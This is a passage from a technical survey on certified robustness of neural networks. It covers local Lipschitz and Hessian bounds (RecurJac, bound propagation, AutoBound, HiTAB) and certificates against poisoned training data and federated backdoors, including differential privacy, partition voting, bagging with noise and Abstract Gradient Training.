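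Wei and colleagues compared this bound with one for ordinary networks, using randomly initialised tanh networks with two inputs, 16 neurons per hidden layer and two to five layers. The bound for ordinary networks grew much faster with depth. They acknowledge that 1-Lipschitz layers limit what a network can represent, and that their bound is exact only in degenerate cases. They reduce the effect of this looseness by splitting the input space into small boxes, which is practical for systems with few inputs.

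Vázquez, Lu and Nowicki (2026), in *Convex Equilibrium Potentials for Monge–Ampère*, consider equilibrium networks, which have no fixed number of layers. The hidden state z solves the equation

z = softplus(Wz + Ax + b),

and the network finds it by applying the right-hand side repeatedly until z stops changing. The entries of W are nonnegative and each row adds up to at most q, where q is less than 1. As q approaches 1, the iteration takes longer to settle and the network behaves like a deeper one. Their application is a differential equation that involves the determinant of the Hessian, so errors in curvature matter directly.

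A direct estimate multiplies the largest possible amplification by the largest possible curvature of softplus, and grows like 1/(1 − q)³. But a softplus neuron with slope p has second derivative p·(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is close to 1, where the neuron amplifies most. Vázquez and colleagues use this to prove a bound that grows only like 1/(1 − q)², and give a one-neuron network whose curvature grows at the same rate. The table compares the direct estimate, their bound and the curvature of this network when the input and output weights are 1.

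| q | Direct estimate | New bound | Curvature of the one-neuron network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 250 | 100 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 250,000 | 10,000 | 1,256 |
| 0.999 | 250 million | 1 million | about 125,000 |

The exponent of 2 can't be improved, although the constant in front might be. The composition rule has the same weakness as the direct estimate, since it also combines a layer's greatest slope with its greatest curvature. The proof for equilibrium networks doesn't transfer directly to ordinary classifiers, because it requires nonnegative hidden and output weights, as in an input-convex network. Nonnegative weights keep the contributions of different neurons from cancelling.

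## Bounds that hold only near one input (2018–2026)

The composition rule uses each neuron's largest slope and curvature over all inputs. In a small region around one input, most neurons cover only part of their range, so a local bound can use smaller values for both.

### What a small region changes

The neuron in the earlier example is tanh(u) with u = x₁ + 2x₂. If x₁ is between 0 and 0.1 and x₂ is between 0.5 and 0.55, then u is between 1.0 and 1.2. The table shows how narrowing the range of u narrows the ranges of the activation's slope σ′ and second derivative σ″.

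| Range of u | Slope σ′ | Second derivative σ″ |
|---|---|---|
| all values | 0 to 1 | −0.770 to 0.770 |
| 0.6 to 1.6 | 0.151 to 0.712 | −0.770 to −0.277 |
| 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.305 to 0.420 | −0.640 to −0.509 |

In this region the neuron's Lipschitz constant is 0.94 instead of 2.24, and its input-gradient constant is 3.20 instead of 3.85.

The second gain is that σ″ now has a known sign, so the bound can account for cancellation between neurons. For the earlier function tanh(x) − tanh(x + 0.1), the global bound on curvature was 1.54, while the true constant was about 0.20. If x stays between 0.9 and 1.1, subtracting the two ranges of σ″ gives a bound of 0.19, compared with a true value of 0.067. If x stays between 0.99 and 1.01, the bound falls to 0.077 and the true value is about 0.065.

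In a deep network, interval arithmetic can compute the ranges of u by passing a lowest and a highest value through each layer. It ignores the dependence between neurons that share inputs, so the ranges widen with depth. CROWN preserves part of this dependence by bounding each neuron with straight lines.

### Bounding the Jacobian entry by entry

Researchers began by applying this idea to first derivatives. In *RecurJac*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018) computed lower and upper bounds for every entry of the Jacobian over a ball around an input. They described finding a tight bound efficiently, even for this matrix, as "still an open problem".

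Their algorithm takes the range of each neuron's input from a method such as CROWN and converts it into a range of slopes. It then works backwards from the output, multiplying weights by slopes as backpropagation does, but with ranges instead of numbers. Wherever the sign of an intermediate entry is certain, so is the worst slope for that neuron, and the algorithm fixes the slope at that value. It then merges the weight matrices on either side, which leaves a shallower network to bound.

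For one of the test networks, a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network with up to 2,048 neurons per layer, computing one local Lipschitz constant took 10.5 seconds on one processor core. Two variants that work forwards from the input sometimes gave slightly tighter bounds but took one hour and five hours. As the ball around the input grows, the local constant rises until it levels off at a global constant.

Zhang and colleagues also certify a larger radius from the same local constants. Along a path out from the input, they add up the constants of successively larger balls, each over its own step, instead of using the largest constant for the whole path. This tightens the bound because the smaller balls have lower constants. For the margin tanh(x) at x = 2, a single local constant certifies a radius of 1.38. With thin enough steps, the sum certifies a radius as close as desired to 2, the true distance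 to the boundary.

### Slanted lines instead of intervals

In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) treat the backward pass as a second network attached to the first and pass linear bounds through both. The hard step is bounding the product J·s, where J is a derivative from later layers and s is a ReLU's slope, which may be anything from 0 to 1 if the neuron can switch on or off within the region.

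Suppose J lies between −1.5 and 1.5. RecurJac bounds the product by the constants −1.5 and 1.5. Shi and colleagues bound it by two parallel lines, J/2 − 0.75 and J/2 + 0.75, and prove that no other pair of lines is tighter. The lines halve the gap between the bounds, and they still depend on J. If the next step subtracts J/2, the linear bounds give the exact range, −0.75 to 0.75, while the interval bounds give −2.25 to 2.25.

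On a small network with 32 neurons per hidden layer, the method gave 12.28, and the exact constant was 12.13. The next table shows average constants over 100 test images for larger networks, with distance measured as the largest difference in any coordinate.

| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 |
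| MNIST, four layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, six layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 |
| TinyImageNet, six layers, convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 |

The constants are up to about 3,500 times smaller than the product of norms, but they are still too large for a useful certificate. With a constant of 1.05 million, even a margin of 10 certifies a change of only about 0.000005 per pixel, far less than one brightness step, which is about 0.004 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

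Shi and colleagues tighten the bound by branch and bound, allowing a minute per image. They split the problem into two cases, one with a chosen neuron on and one with it off, and bound each case separately. This cut the average bound from 688 to 397 for the fully connected MNIST network, but only from 5,473 to 5,459 for the convolutional one. They acknowledge that their method cannot yet handle deep networks such as ResNet on ImageNet, and that their bounds may be much looser for Euclidean distance.

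None of these numbers bounds M. Extending the technique to second derivatives would require passing bounds through another round of differentiation. Bounding every entry of the Hessian separately would take about 9.4 million ranges for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 3,072 for the gradient.

### Bounding the Taylor remainder

A curvature certificate uses M only to limit the error of a linear approximation around the input. Streeter and Dillon's algorithm AutoBound, from *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series* (2022), bounds this error directly. For a function of one variable, it takes a centre x₀ and an interval around it and finds numbers a and b such that, everywhere in the interval,

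f(x) = f(x₀) + f′(x₀)·(x − x₀) + c·(x − x₀)², with c between a and b.

The value of c may vary with x. Classically, a and b are half the smallest and half the largest values of the second derivative on the interval. *Universal Majorization-Minimization Algorithms* (2023), a follow-up, notes that bounding the second derivative with interval arithmetic can make a and b very loose. AutoBound instead starts from the tightest possible limits for elementary functions, such as the exponential, and combines them using rules for sums, products and compositions.

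The follow-up illustrates AutoBound with the function 1.5·e^(3x) − 25x² on the interval from 0 to 1, centred at ½. Half the second derivative ranges from −18 to 111. But c is a weighted average of that quantity along the path from the centre to x, with the most weight near the centre, so it can't reach those extremes. The narrowest valid limits are −5.6 and 28.3, a range almost four times narrower. AutoBound's rules attain these limits here because they bound the quadratic term exactly and the exponential as tightly as possible.

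AutoBound also handles functions of many variables and runs in JAX, a library for automatic differentiation. With n inputs, however, c becomes an n-by-n array of ranges, which again has 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image. The 2022 work demonstrates four uses, none of them a robustness certificate: deriving optimisation algorithms, minimising a loss globally by branch and bound, bounding integrals, and sharpening Jensen's inequality.

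### Local Hessian bounds

Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, bound the Hessian over a region. Their goal is reachability analysis, which determines the outputs a network can produce from a given set of inputs, so that they can check that a neural controller keeps a vehicle away from obstacles. The same mathematics applies to certificates, because proving that a prediction is stable means bounding the margin from below over a region.

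For two-layer networks, the local bounds use the same pair of extreme matrices as Singla and Feizi, but with each neuron's local range of σ″. For deeper networks, they use the same sum over layers, but with each neuron's local limits on slope and curvature, and with a local version of LipLT in place of the product of norms.

LipLT subtracts a linear part from each activation. Setting its slope to the midpoint of the neuron's slope range gives the exact Jacobian norm when the region shrinks to a point, but can give a looser bound than the product of norms when neurons have different ranges. In an example from the paper, the product gives 6.22 and the midpoint gives 6.55. Sharifi and Fazlyab instead use half of each neuron's largest slope, which gives 6.08 in this example and provably never exceeds the product. For a two-layer network, however, this bound stays halfway between the exact Jacobian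 norm and the product of norms even when the region is a single point.

With a Hessian bound, the largest output over a region is at most the value at the centre plus a gradient term and a quadratic term. If this bound is too loose, branch and bound refines it by repeatedly splitting the box with the highest upper bound and bounding the pieces. The algorithm stops when the highest upper bound is within a chosen tolerance of the best value found so far. It eventually reaches any tolerance, but there is no limit on how many boxes it may need, so this doesn't contradict the hardness theorems.

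Their largest test was a controller for a simulated quadrotor, with six inputs, two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons and three outputs. Using Lipschitz constants alone, branch and bound needed 4.89 million branches and 679 seconds at tolerance 0.01. Adding the gradient and the Hessian bound reduced this to 0.93 million branches and 386 seconds. How tight the constants were mattered about as much:

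| Lipschitz constants from | Branches | Run time | Time to compute the constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 1.67 million | 711 s | 0.06 s |
| Local LipLT | 0.93 million | 375 s | 0.16 s |
| LipSDP | 0.46 million | 181 s | 7.4 s |

Seven seconds of semidefinite programming therefore shortened the branching by more than three minutes. LipSDP is practical here because the network has only 64 hidden neurons.

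### The exact Hessian at the centre

A bound that adds the norms of the layers' terms generally stays above the true Hessian norm however small the region becomes. In May 2026, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, presented a method called HiTAB that avoids this. It computes the Hessian H exactly at the centre of the region and bounds only how fast the Hessian can change. Let T be the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian. Then

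f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ + ½·δᵀHδ + (T/6)·‖δ‖³.

The term δᵀHδ is the curvature along δ times the squared length of δ. Only the last term is uncertain, and it shrinks with the cube of the distance.

T needs its own composition rule. For f(g(x)) with functions of one variable, it is

T_h ≤ T_f·L_g³ + 3·M_f·L_g·M_g + L_f·T_g,

where h is the composed function. The three terms come from differentiating the chain rule twice more. For tanh, T is 2, so the rule gives 5.78 for tanh(tanh(x)), whose true value is 4. For a layer with many neurons, part of the bound adds up the neurons' contributions as if all their Hessians changed in the same direction, so wide layers add looseness. An error in L_g now counts cubed. Overestimating it by a factor of 3 can make T 27 times too large.

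Entesari and Fazlyab compute L_f, M and T once, before any branching. T is valid for all inputs, and only the value, gradient and Hessian at the centre change from box to box.

Finding the largest value of the cubic expression over a region is itself a hard problem, so HiTAB bounds each term separately. For a ball of radius ε, it adds

g·ε + ½·λ·ε² + (T/6)·ε³

to the value at the centre, where g is the gradient's length and λ is the largest eigenvalue of H, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. The bound improves on the one using M whenever ε is at most 3·(M − λ)/T. HiTAB also computes the two simpler bounds, which takes almost no extra work, and keeps the smallest of the three.

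Separating the terms loosens the bounds. The table shows how far each bound exceeds the true maximum for tanh(x) around x = 1.

| Bound | Overshoot, ε = 0.5 | Overshoot, ε = 0.1 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_f only | 0.356 | 0.061 | 6 times |
| Gradient and M | 0.163 | 0.0069 | 23 times |
| HiTAB, terms bounded separately | 0.108 | 0.0034 | 32 times |
| Cubic expression maximised exactly | 0.028 | 0.00023 | 124 times |

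The function curves downwards at x = 1, but HiTAB's formula replaces this helpful curvature with zero, so the bound's overshoot still shrinks roughly with the square of ε. As the region shrinks, HiTAB's advantage over the M bound approaches a constant factor. Entesari and Fazlyab report that tighter numerical solutions brought only modest gains for the extra computation in their experiments, but they expect larger gains for Euclidean balls.

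A third-order bound doesn't always give a larger certified radius than M. For the margin tanh(x) at x = 2, the third-order bound gives 1.31 and M gives 1.49, because the cubic term dominates at that distance.

### The quadrotor test

Entesari and Fazlyab tested HiTAB on the same kind of quadrotor controller, again with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons. They trained it to imitate a conventional controller that flies to a target past two spherical obstacles, then bounded the states the quadrotor could reach over ten steps, or one second of flight. They compared HiTAB with Sharifi and Fazlyab's method, using LipLT for the Lipschitz constants in both.

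| Tolerance | Method | Branches | Time | Time per branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Gradient and local Hessian bound | 908,000 | 320 s | 0.35 ms |
| 0.01 | HiTAB | 119,700 | 109 s | 0.91 ms |
| 0.001 | Gradient and local Hessian bound | 1,613,000 | 555 s | 0.34 ms |
| 0.001 | HiTAB | 434,800 | 531 s | 1.22 ms |

At the looser tolerance, HiTAB needed about an eighth of the branches and a third of the time. At the tighter one, it needed about a quarter of the branches, but the difference in time was smaller than the variation between runs. Each branch takes HiTAB roughly three times as long because it computes a Hessian and its largest eigenvalue. The code ran on CPUs, and Entesari and Fazlyab expect a GPU version to be considerably faster.

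The test omits a promising comparison using LipSDP. In the 2024 experiments, replacing LipLT with LipSDP halved the number of branches at tolerance 0.01 without any third-order information, and at 0.001 it cut the time from 662 to 455 seconds. HiTAB's T depends on the cube of a Lipschitz constant, so LipSDP might help it even more.

### What more inputs do

Branch and bound on inputs works with boxes, because boxes divide neatly into smaller boxes and balls do not. But the corners of a box are far from its centre. If each of n coordinates can change by up to ε, a corner is √n·ε away. The quadratic term therefore gains a factor of n, and the cubic term a factor of n^1.5. (A proposition in Sharifi and Fazlyab's paper has the sign of the exponent wrong and divides by n, but its proof gives the correct factor.)

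If every pixel value can change by up to ε = 8/255 and M is only 6, the quadratic term (M/2)·n·ε² is 0.018 for six inputs but 9.1 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. That is more than four times the margin of 2 in the earlier examples.

Splitting can't make up for this. Halving every coordinate once produces 2ⁿ boxes, which is 64 for the quadrotor and about 10⁹²⁵ for the image. Splitting only a few of the image's coordinates barely helps. With 262,144 boxes, the algorithm can halve each of the quadrotor's six coordinates three times, which makes the quadratic term 64 times smaller. For the image, that many boxes is enough to halve only 18 coordinates once, which reduces the quadratic term by 0.4%.

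Shi and colleagues avoid this direct dependence on n by splitting the ranges of neurons. Splitting is less effective for smooth networks, because one split fixes a ReLU's slope at 0 or 1 but only narrows the range of a tanh neuron's slopes.

Neither Sharifi and Fazlyab nor Entesari and Fazlyab tested their methods on images. Singla and Feizi's local curvature bound worked on 784-pixel digits, but only for two-layer networks. HiTAB's formula for a Euclidean ball, which has no factor of n, could in principle certify an image without branching. A CIFAR-10 Hessian occupies about 38 megabytes and takes 3,072 Hessian-vector products to compute, which is practical once per image and rival class but not for hundreds of thousands of boxes. Whether the certified radius would be useful depends on how loose the bound on T becomes in a network large enough to classify photographs.

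## Certificates against poisoned data that avoid the constant (2020–2026)

The certificate for CRFL, the federated backdoor defence, depends on the data constant L_Z and requires a convex loss, so better curvature bounds don't fix it. Other certificates against altered training data need neither. Some limit each example's influence directly, some combine the votes of many separately trained models, some add noise to the training data, and some track every model that training could produce.

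### Clipping each gradient

Clipping replaces L_Z with a limit that the defender chooses. If the gradient for a training example is longer than C, the algorithm shortens it to length C. No matter how an attacker changes a record, the sum over the batch moves by at most 2C, because the record's clipped gradient has length at most C before and after the change. The Lipschitz bound on the same movement is L_Z·‖δ‖, where δ is the change to the record. With C = 1, the Lipschitz bound is tighter only for changes shorter than 0.001 if the bound on L_Z is 2,000, or shorter than about 0.18 if L_Z is 11, as in CRFL's logistic regression example.

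Both bounds hold with clipping, because clipping moves each gradient to the nearest point in a ball of radius C, which never increases the distance between two gradients. The sum of the clipped gradients therefore changes by at most the smaller of 2C and L_Z·‖δ‖.

Clipping only limits what a record does directly in one training step. Afterwards, training on clean and on altered data continues from two different models, and CRFL needed convexity to stop the gap between them from growing. Differential privacy, a standard developed to protect personal data, deals with this by adding noise at every step. Training is differentially private with parameters ε and τ if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set of possible trained models,

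probability with one dataset ≤ e^ε · probability with the other + τ.

The proof compares the noisy updates that the two datasets would give to the same model, then adds up the differences over all steps. This avoids tracking two diverging models, so the loss can have any shape.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, apply this to whole clients. The server shortens each client's update to a fixed length S and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. Let F_A and F_B be the network's average confidence in its top two classes over the randomness of training. The prediction stays the same as long as the number of malicious clients is below

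(1/(2ε)) · ln[ (F_A·(e^ε − 1) + τ) / (F_B·(e^ε − 1) + τ) ].

These clients may change their data, labels and updates however they like. CRFL had to assume a limit on how much attackers scale their updates, whereas here the server enforces one.

The best result on MNIST was for telling zeros from ones, with 200 clients and ε of about 0.63. The certificate held for up to about 4 malicious clients, and accuracy on clean data was 97%. At this noise level, the formula gives a limit of only 4.5 malicious clients even if the network is completely confident. More noise would lower ε, which raises the limit for a given confidence, but it would also make the network less confident.

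Two details could reduce the limit of 4.5. Xie, Li and colleagues estimate the average confidence from 1,000 trained models, and their main results treat the estimate as exact. If all 1,000 models were certain, the allowance for sampling error used earlier for CRFL would give confidences of 0.941 and 0.059, and the limit would fall to 2.2. Xie, Li and colleagues also match the noise to a movement of S in the sum, which is correct when a client joins or leaves, but turning an honest client into a malicious one can move the sum by 2S. Accounting for this would roughly halve the limit.

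The paper gives a second guarantee that weakens gradually as the number of attackers grows. It limits how far attackers can reduce the expected loss on their own objective, for example the loss on backdoored images when the attacker's chosen class counts as correct. With ε = 0.63, each malicious client can reduce this loss to no less than about 53% of its previous value, apart from a small term that depends on τ. Both guarantees also hold for individual records if the clients clip each example's gradient and add noise during their own training.

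### Letting separate models vote

Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (2020) divides the training data into disjoint parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. A record affects only the model trained on its part, so changing it can move at most one vote. If the top two classes have 2,000 and 600 votes, an attacker has to alter at least 700 records to produce a tie. This guarantee holds for any training algorithm, however much the attacker changes each record.

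The downside is that each model is trained on little data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method used 3,000 models for MNIST, which leaves each model 20 of the 60,000 labelled training images. Using fewer parts would make the models more accurate, but each altered record could change a larger share of the votes.

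Federated learning makes the problem harder because a malicious client influences everyone else through the shared model. Cao and colleagues (2021) limit this by training many shared models, for example 500, each with a different subset of clients, and having the models vote. If 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious and each model uses 10 random clients, about 18% of the models will include an attacker, and the votes of the rest will be unaffected.

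Bagging applies the same idea to records by training each model on a small random sample, or bag, of the full dataset. If each bag contains 50 images and the attacker has altered 0.5% of the dataset, about 22% of bags contain at least one altered image. No class's share of the vote can therefore change by more than 22 percentage points, so the attacker cannot overturn a lead of more than 44 points.

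### Adding noise to the training data

RAB, by Weber and colleagues, treats the training set as one long input. It adds Gaussian noise to the features of every training example, trains many models on separately noised copies and combines their predictions by vote. The proof for randomised smoothing works for any function of the noisy input, including one that trains a model and uses it to classify a test input, so it requires neither a bound on L_Z nor convexity.

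RAB's radius limits the combined length of all the changes. If the attacker changes m records by r each, this length is r·√m. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a winning vote share of 0.99, the smoothing formula gives a radius of 1.16. That allows a change of 0.116 to each of 100 images, or 0.0047 to each of MNIST's 60,000 training images. To also cover a backdoor pattern in the test input, the defender adds noise to that input and includes the pattern's squared length when computing the combined length.

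The limit on the total is a problem if the attacker can make larger changes to some records. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) therefore combines bagging with noise. Most bags contain few altered records, and the noise partly hides them. The certificate covers attacks that stay within limits on both the number of altered records and the size of each change.

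A simplified version of their calculation shows how the two limits interact. It uses the bags of 50 images from the last example, noise of 0.5 and an unaltered test input, and bounds how far the attack can shift any vote share.

| Largest change to each altered image | Largest shift in a vote share |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.9 percentage points |
| 1 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 21.3 |
| unlimited | 22.2 |

Limiting the size of the changes helps a lot when the limit is 0.5 and hardly at all when it is 2. Rose and Oprea found the same pattern in their MNIST experiments, which also used noise of 0.5 but a tighter calculation. The method could certify a substantially larger fraction of altered images than bagging alone when changes were limited to 1, but the advantage almost disappeared when the limit was 2. More noise would hide larger changes but make the images harder to learn from.

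The gain over RAB was much clearer. On the task of telling 1s from 7s in MNIST, Rose and Oprea allowed a change of length 1 to each altered training image and another to the test image. Their certified accuracy was above 45% with 2% of the training images altered, while RAB's certificates became useless beyond 0.5%. Two per cent is about 260 images, so the combined length of the changes is about 16. Even if 10,000 models voted unanimously, RAB would need noise of about 5 to certify that length, and pixel values only run from 0 to 1.

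Altered labels are harder to handle because flipping a label at random removes the only information about the correct answer. Label noise improved on plain bagging only for tasks with two classes. On the 1s and 7s, strong noise on both images and labels extended the certificate to 3.5% of the training set. The method also requires training 10,000 models for the MNIST tasks and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

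### Tracking every reachable model

Sosnin and colleagues certify a single model trained in the ordinary way. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, tracks the lowest and highest possible values of every parameter. At first the two are equal, because the attacker can't affect the initial parameters. At each step, the method uses interval arithmetic to bound each example's gradient over all the parameters that training could have reached and all the changes the attacker could make to that example. It then uses these bounds to update the parameter ranges.

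These gradient ranges replace L_Z. An interval only has to cover a given example and its allowed changes, rather than every possible example as a bound on L_Z must, so it can be useful even where no finite L_Z exists. In a ReLU network, for example, the interval for an uncertain slope can run from 0 to 1.

For the loss (wx − y)² with w = 0.5, x = 1 and y = 1, the gradient with respect to w is 2x(wx − y) = −1. No finite L_Z exists, because the gradient's rate of change with x is unbounded. If the attacker can change x by at most 0.1, interval arithmetic bounds the gradient between −1.21 and −0.81, while the true range is −1 to −0.99. The computed interval is 40 times wider because interval arithmetic lets the two occurrences of x in the formula take different values.

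If the attacker can alter n records in a batch, the method adds the effects of the n alterations that could raise the gradient most to get an upper bound, and of the n that could lower it most to get a lower bound. It chooses these records separately for each parameter, although a real attacker would have to alter the same records for all of them. Larger batches tighten the bounds because the n altered records make up a smaller share of the average.

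Over many steps, the ranges can grow even if no further altered data arrive. Suppose the loss has a constant curvature β in a single parameter and the learning rate is η. Each training step brings two models closer by multiplying the gap between them by 1 − ηβ. Interval arithmetic does not account for the link between the parameter and its gradient. It combines the highest parameter value with the lowest gradient, and the lowest value with the highest gradient, so the range widens by a factor of 1 + ηβ. With ηβ = 0.1, after 100 steps the true gap is 0.00003 times its original size, while the interval is almost 14,000 times its original width. CRFL's proof has the same growth factor because it does not assume convexity, but interval arithmetic produces it even for a convex loss.

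Useful guarantees therefore often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. The bounds also get looser in deeper networks, and multi-class classification is harder than regression or two-class problems. Altered labels can be especially damaging. For a two-class network with 128 hidden neurons, 5 flipped labels loosened the bounds about as much as small changes to the features of 200 examples.

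Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on a network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. They trained it without images of the rarest disease, then retrained only its last layers with batches of 6,000 images, half of which showed that disease and might have been altered. The certified accuracy after retraining was higher than the original network's accuracy until an attacker could change every pixel by 0.02 in about 500 images per batch, or mislabel about 600.

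On MNIST with flipped labels, Deep Partition Aggregation's certificates were at least as good as Abstract Gradient Training's at every attack size, though it needed 3,000 models. Abstract Gradient Training usually takes less than twice as long as training one model. It assumes that the initial parameters and the order of the data stay fixed, so its certificate covers one particular training run.

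The method can also handle records that the attacker replaces entirely, but only if training clips every entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. The n replacements then contribute at most nκ in either direction to each entry of the sum. This is the same idea as limiting the gradient's length to C, with a similar tradeoff. A smaller κ gives tighter bounds, but too small a value slows learning and lowers accuracy.

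### Exact certificates for small models

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to mixed-integer programs, which can preserve the links between parameters that intervals lose. One program can cover several training steps, but it needs a separate copy of the parameters for each step. To keep it manageable, the program can include only a window of recent steps and use the ranges already computed for earlier ones.

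Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, encode the altered data, every training step and the final prediction in a single mixed-integer program. Solving it finds an attack and proves that no other attack does more damage. They describe the method as the first exact certificate for gradient-based training, but they demonstrated it only on small linear models. Its main use for now may be to show where faster methods lose accuracy.

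Another route to an exact answer replaces the network with a simpler model. In a very wide network, each parameter hardly moves during training, so the output stays close to a linear function of the parameters. What the network learns then depends on the training labels and on the neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x′),

which measures how similarly two inputs affect the initial parameters. With a suitable loss, training becomes a support vector machine, a convex problem with well-understood solutions. According to Rose and Oprea, Sabanayagam and colleagues and Gosch and colleagues have used the kernel to certify graph neural networks, which classify linked data such as the members of a social network, against altered training data and labels.

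The certificate needs no bound on how the gradient responds to the data when only the labels change, because the kernel stays the same. Changing the features alters the kernel, so the proof must bound how much the gradients ∇_w f can vary. This is much the same as bounding L_Z, but for one known set of parameters instead of every set that training might reach.

As Sosnin and colleagues point out, the kernel describes a network exactly only in the limit of infinite width. Real networks have finite width, so a proof about the kernel model does not automatically hold for the network it approximates. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) continues the work on altered labels and covers voting ensembles as well as individual networks.

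### When the size of the change matters

The certificates offer different protection for different amounts of training:

| Method | What it limits | Models trained | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRFL, using L_Z | size of each change, given the attackers' number and strength | 1, then 1,000 noisy copies | needs a convex loss |
| Clipping and noise | number of malicious clients or altered records | 1,000 in the experiments | noise lowers accuracy |
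| Partition voting | number of altered records | 3,000 for MNIST | little data per model |
| Bagging and noise | number of altered records and size of each change | 1,000 to 10,000 | little benefit from a size limit once changes are large |
| Reachable parameters | number of altered records per batch and, without clipping, size of each change | 1 | loosens with depth and training time |

Counting records is the natural way to measure the attack when an attacker completely controls a few of them. Partition voting also covers changed labels, unlike the radius in the CRFL example.

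Certificates that count altered records fail when someone can change every record slightly. For example, a company that supplies photographs could add a faint pattern to all of them. Every model in a partition or bagging ensemble would then train on altered data. Clipping gradients to norm C would bound the change in each example's gradient only by 2C, however faint the pattern. A useful guarantee would need a limit on the size of the changes.

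RAB provides a certificate that allows small changes to every training record, but its radius of 0.0047 per MNIST image is only slightly more than one brightness step in a single pixel. Reachable-parameter methods can also allow such changes. Sosnin and colleagues included a case with every record altered in a test on household electricity data, where the bounds loosened as the number of altered records increased.

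A tight bound on L_Z would be valuable here. If every record changes by at most 0.001 and L_Z is 11, the average gradient at a given model moves by at most 0.011, however many records there are. Clipping with C = 1 allows a movement of 2, about 180 times as much. A bound of 2,000 on L_Z would also allow a movement of 2, so it would not improve on clipping.

Such a bound could also strengthen certificates that don't currently use it. Privacy-based methods could certify more altered records if each could move the sum by at most L_Z·‖δ‖, because noise hides a small movement of the gradient much better than a large one. Rose and Oprea's current method treats training as a black box, but they suggest that properties of the learning algorithm, such as smoothness with respect to the data, could tighten their certificates.
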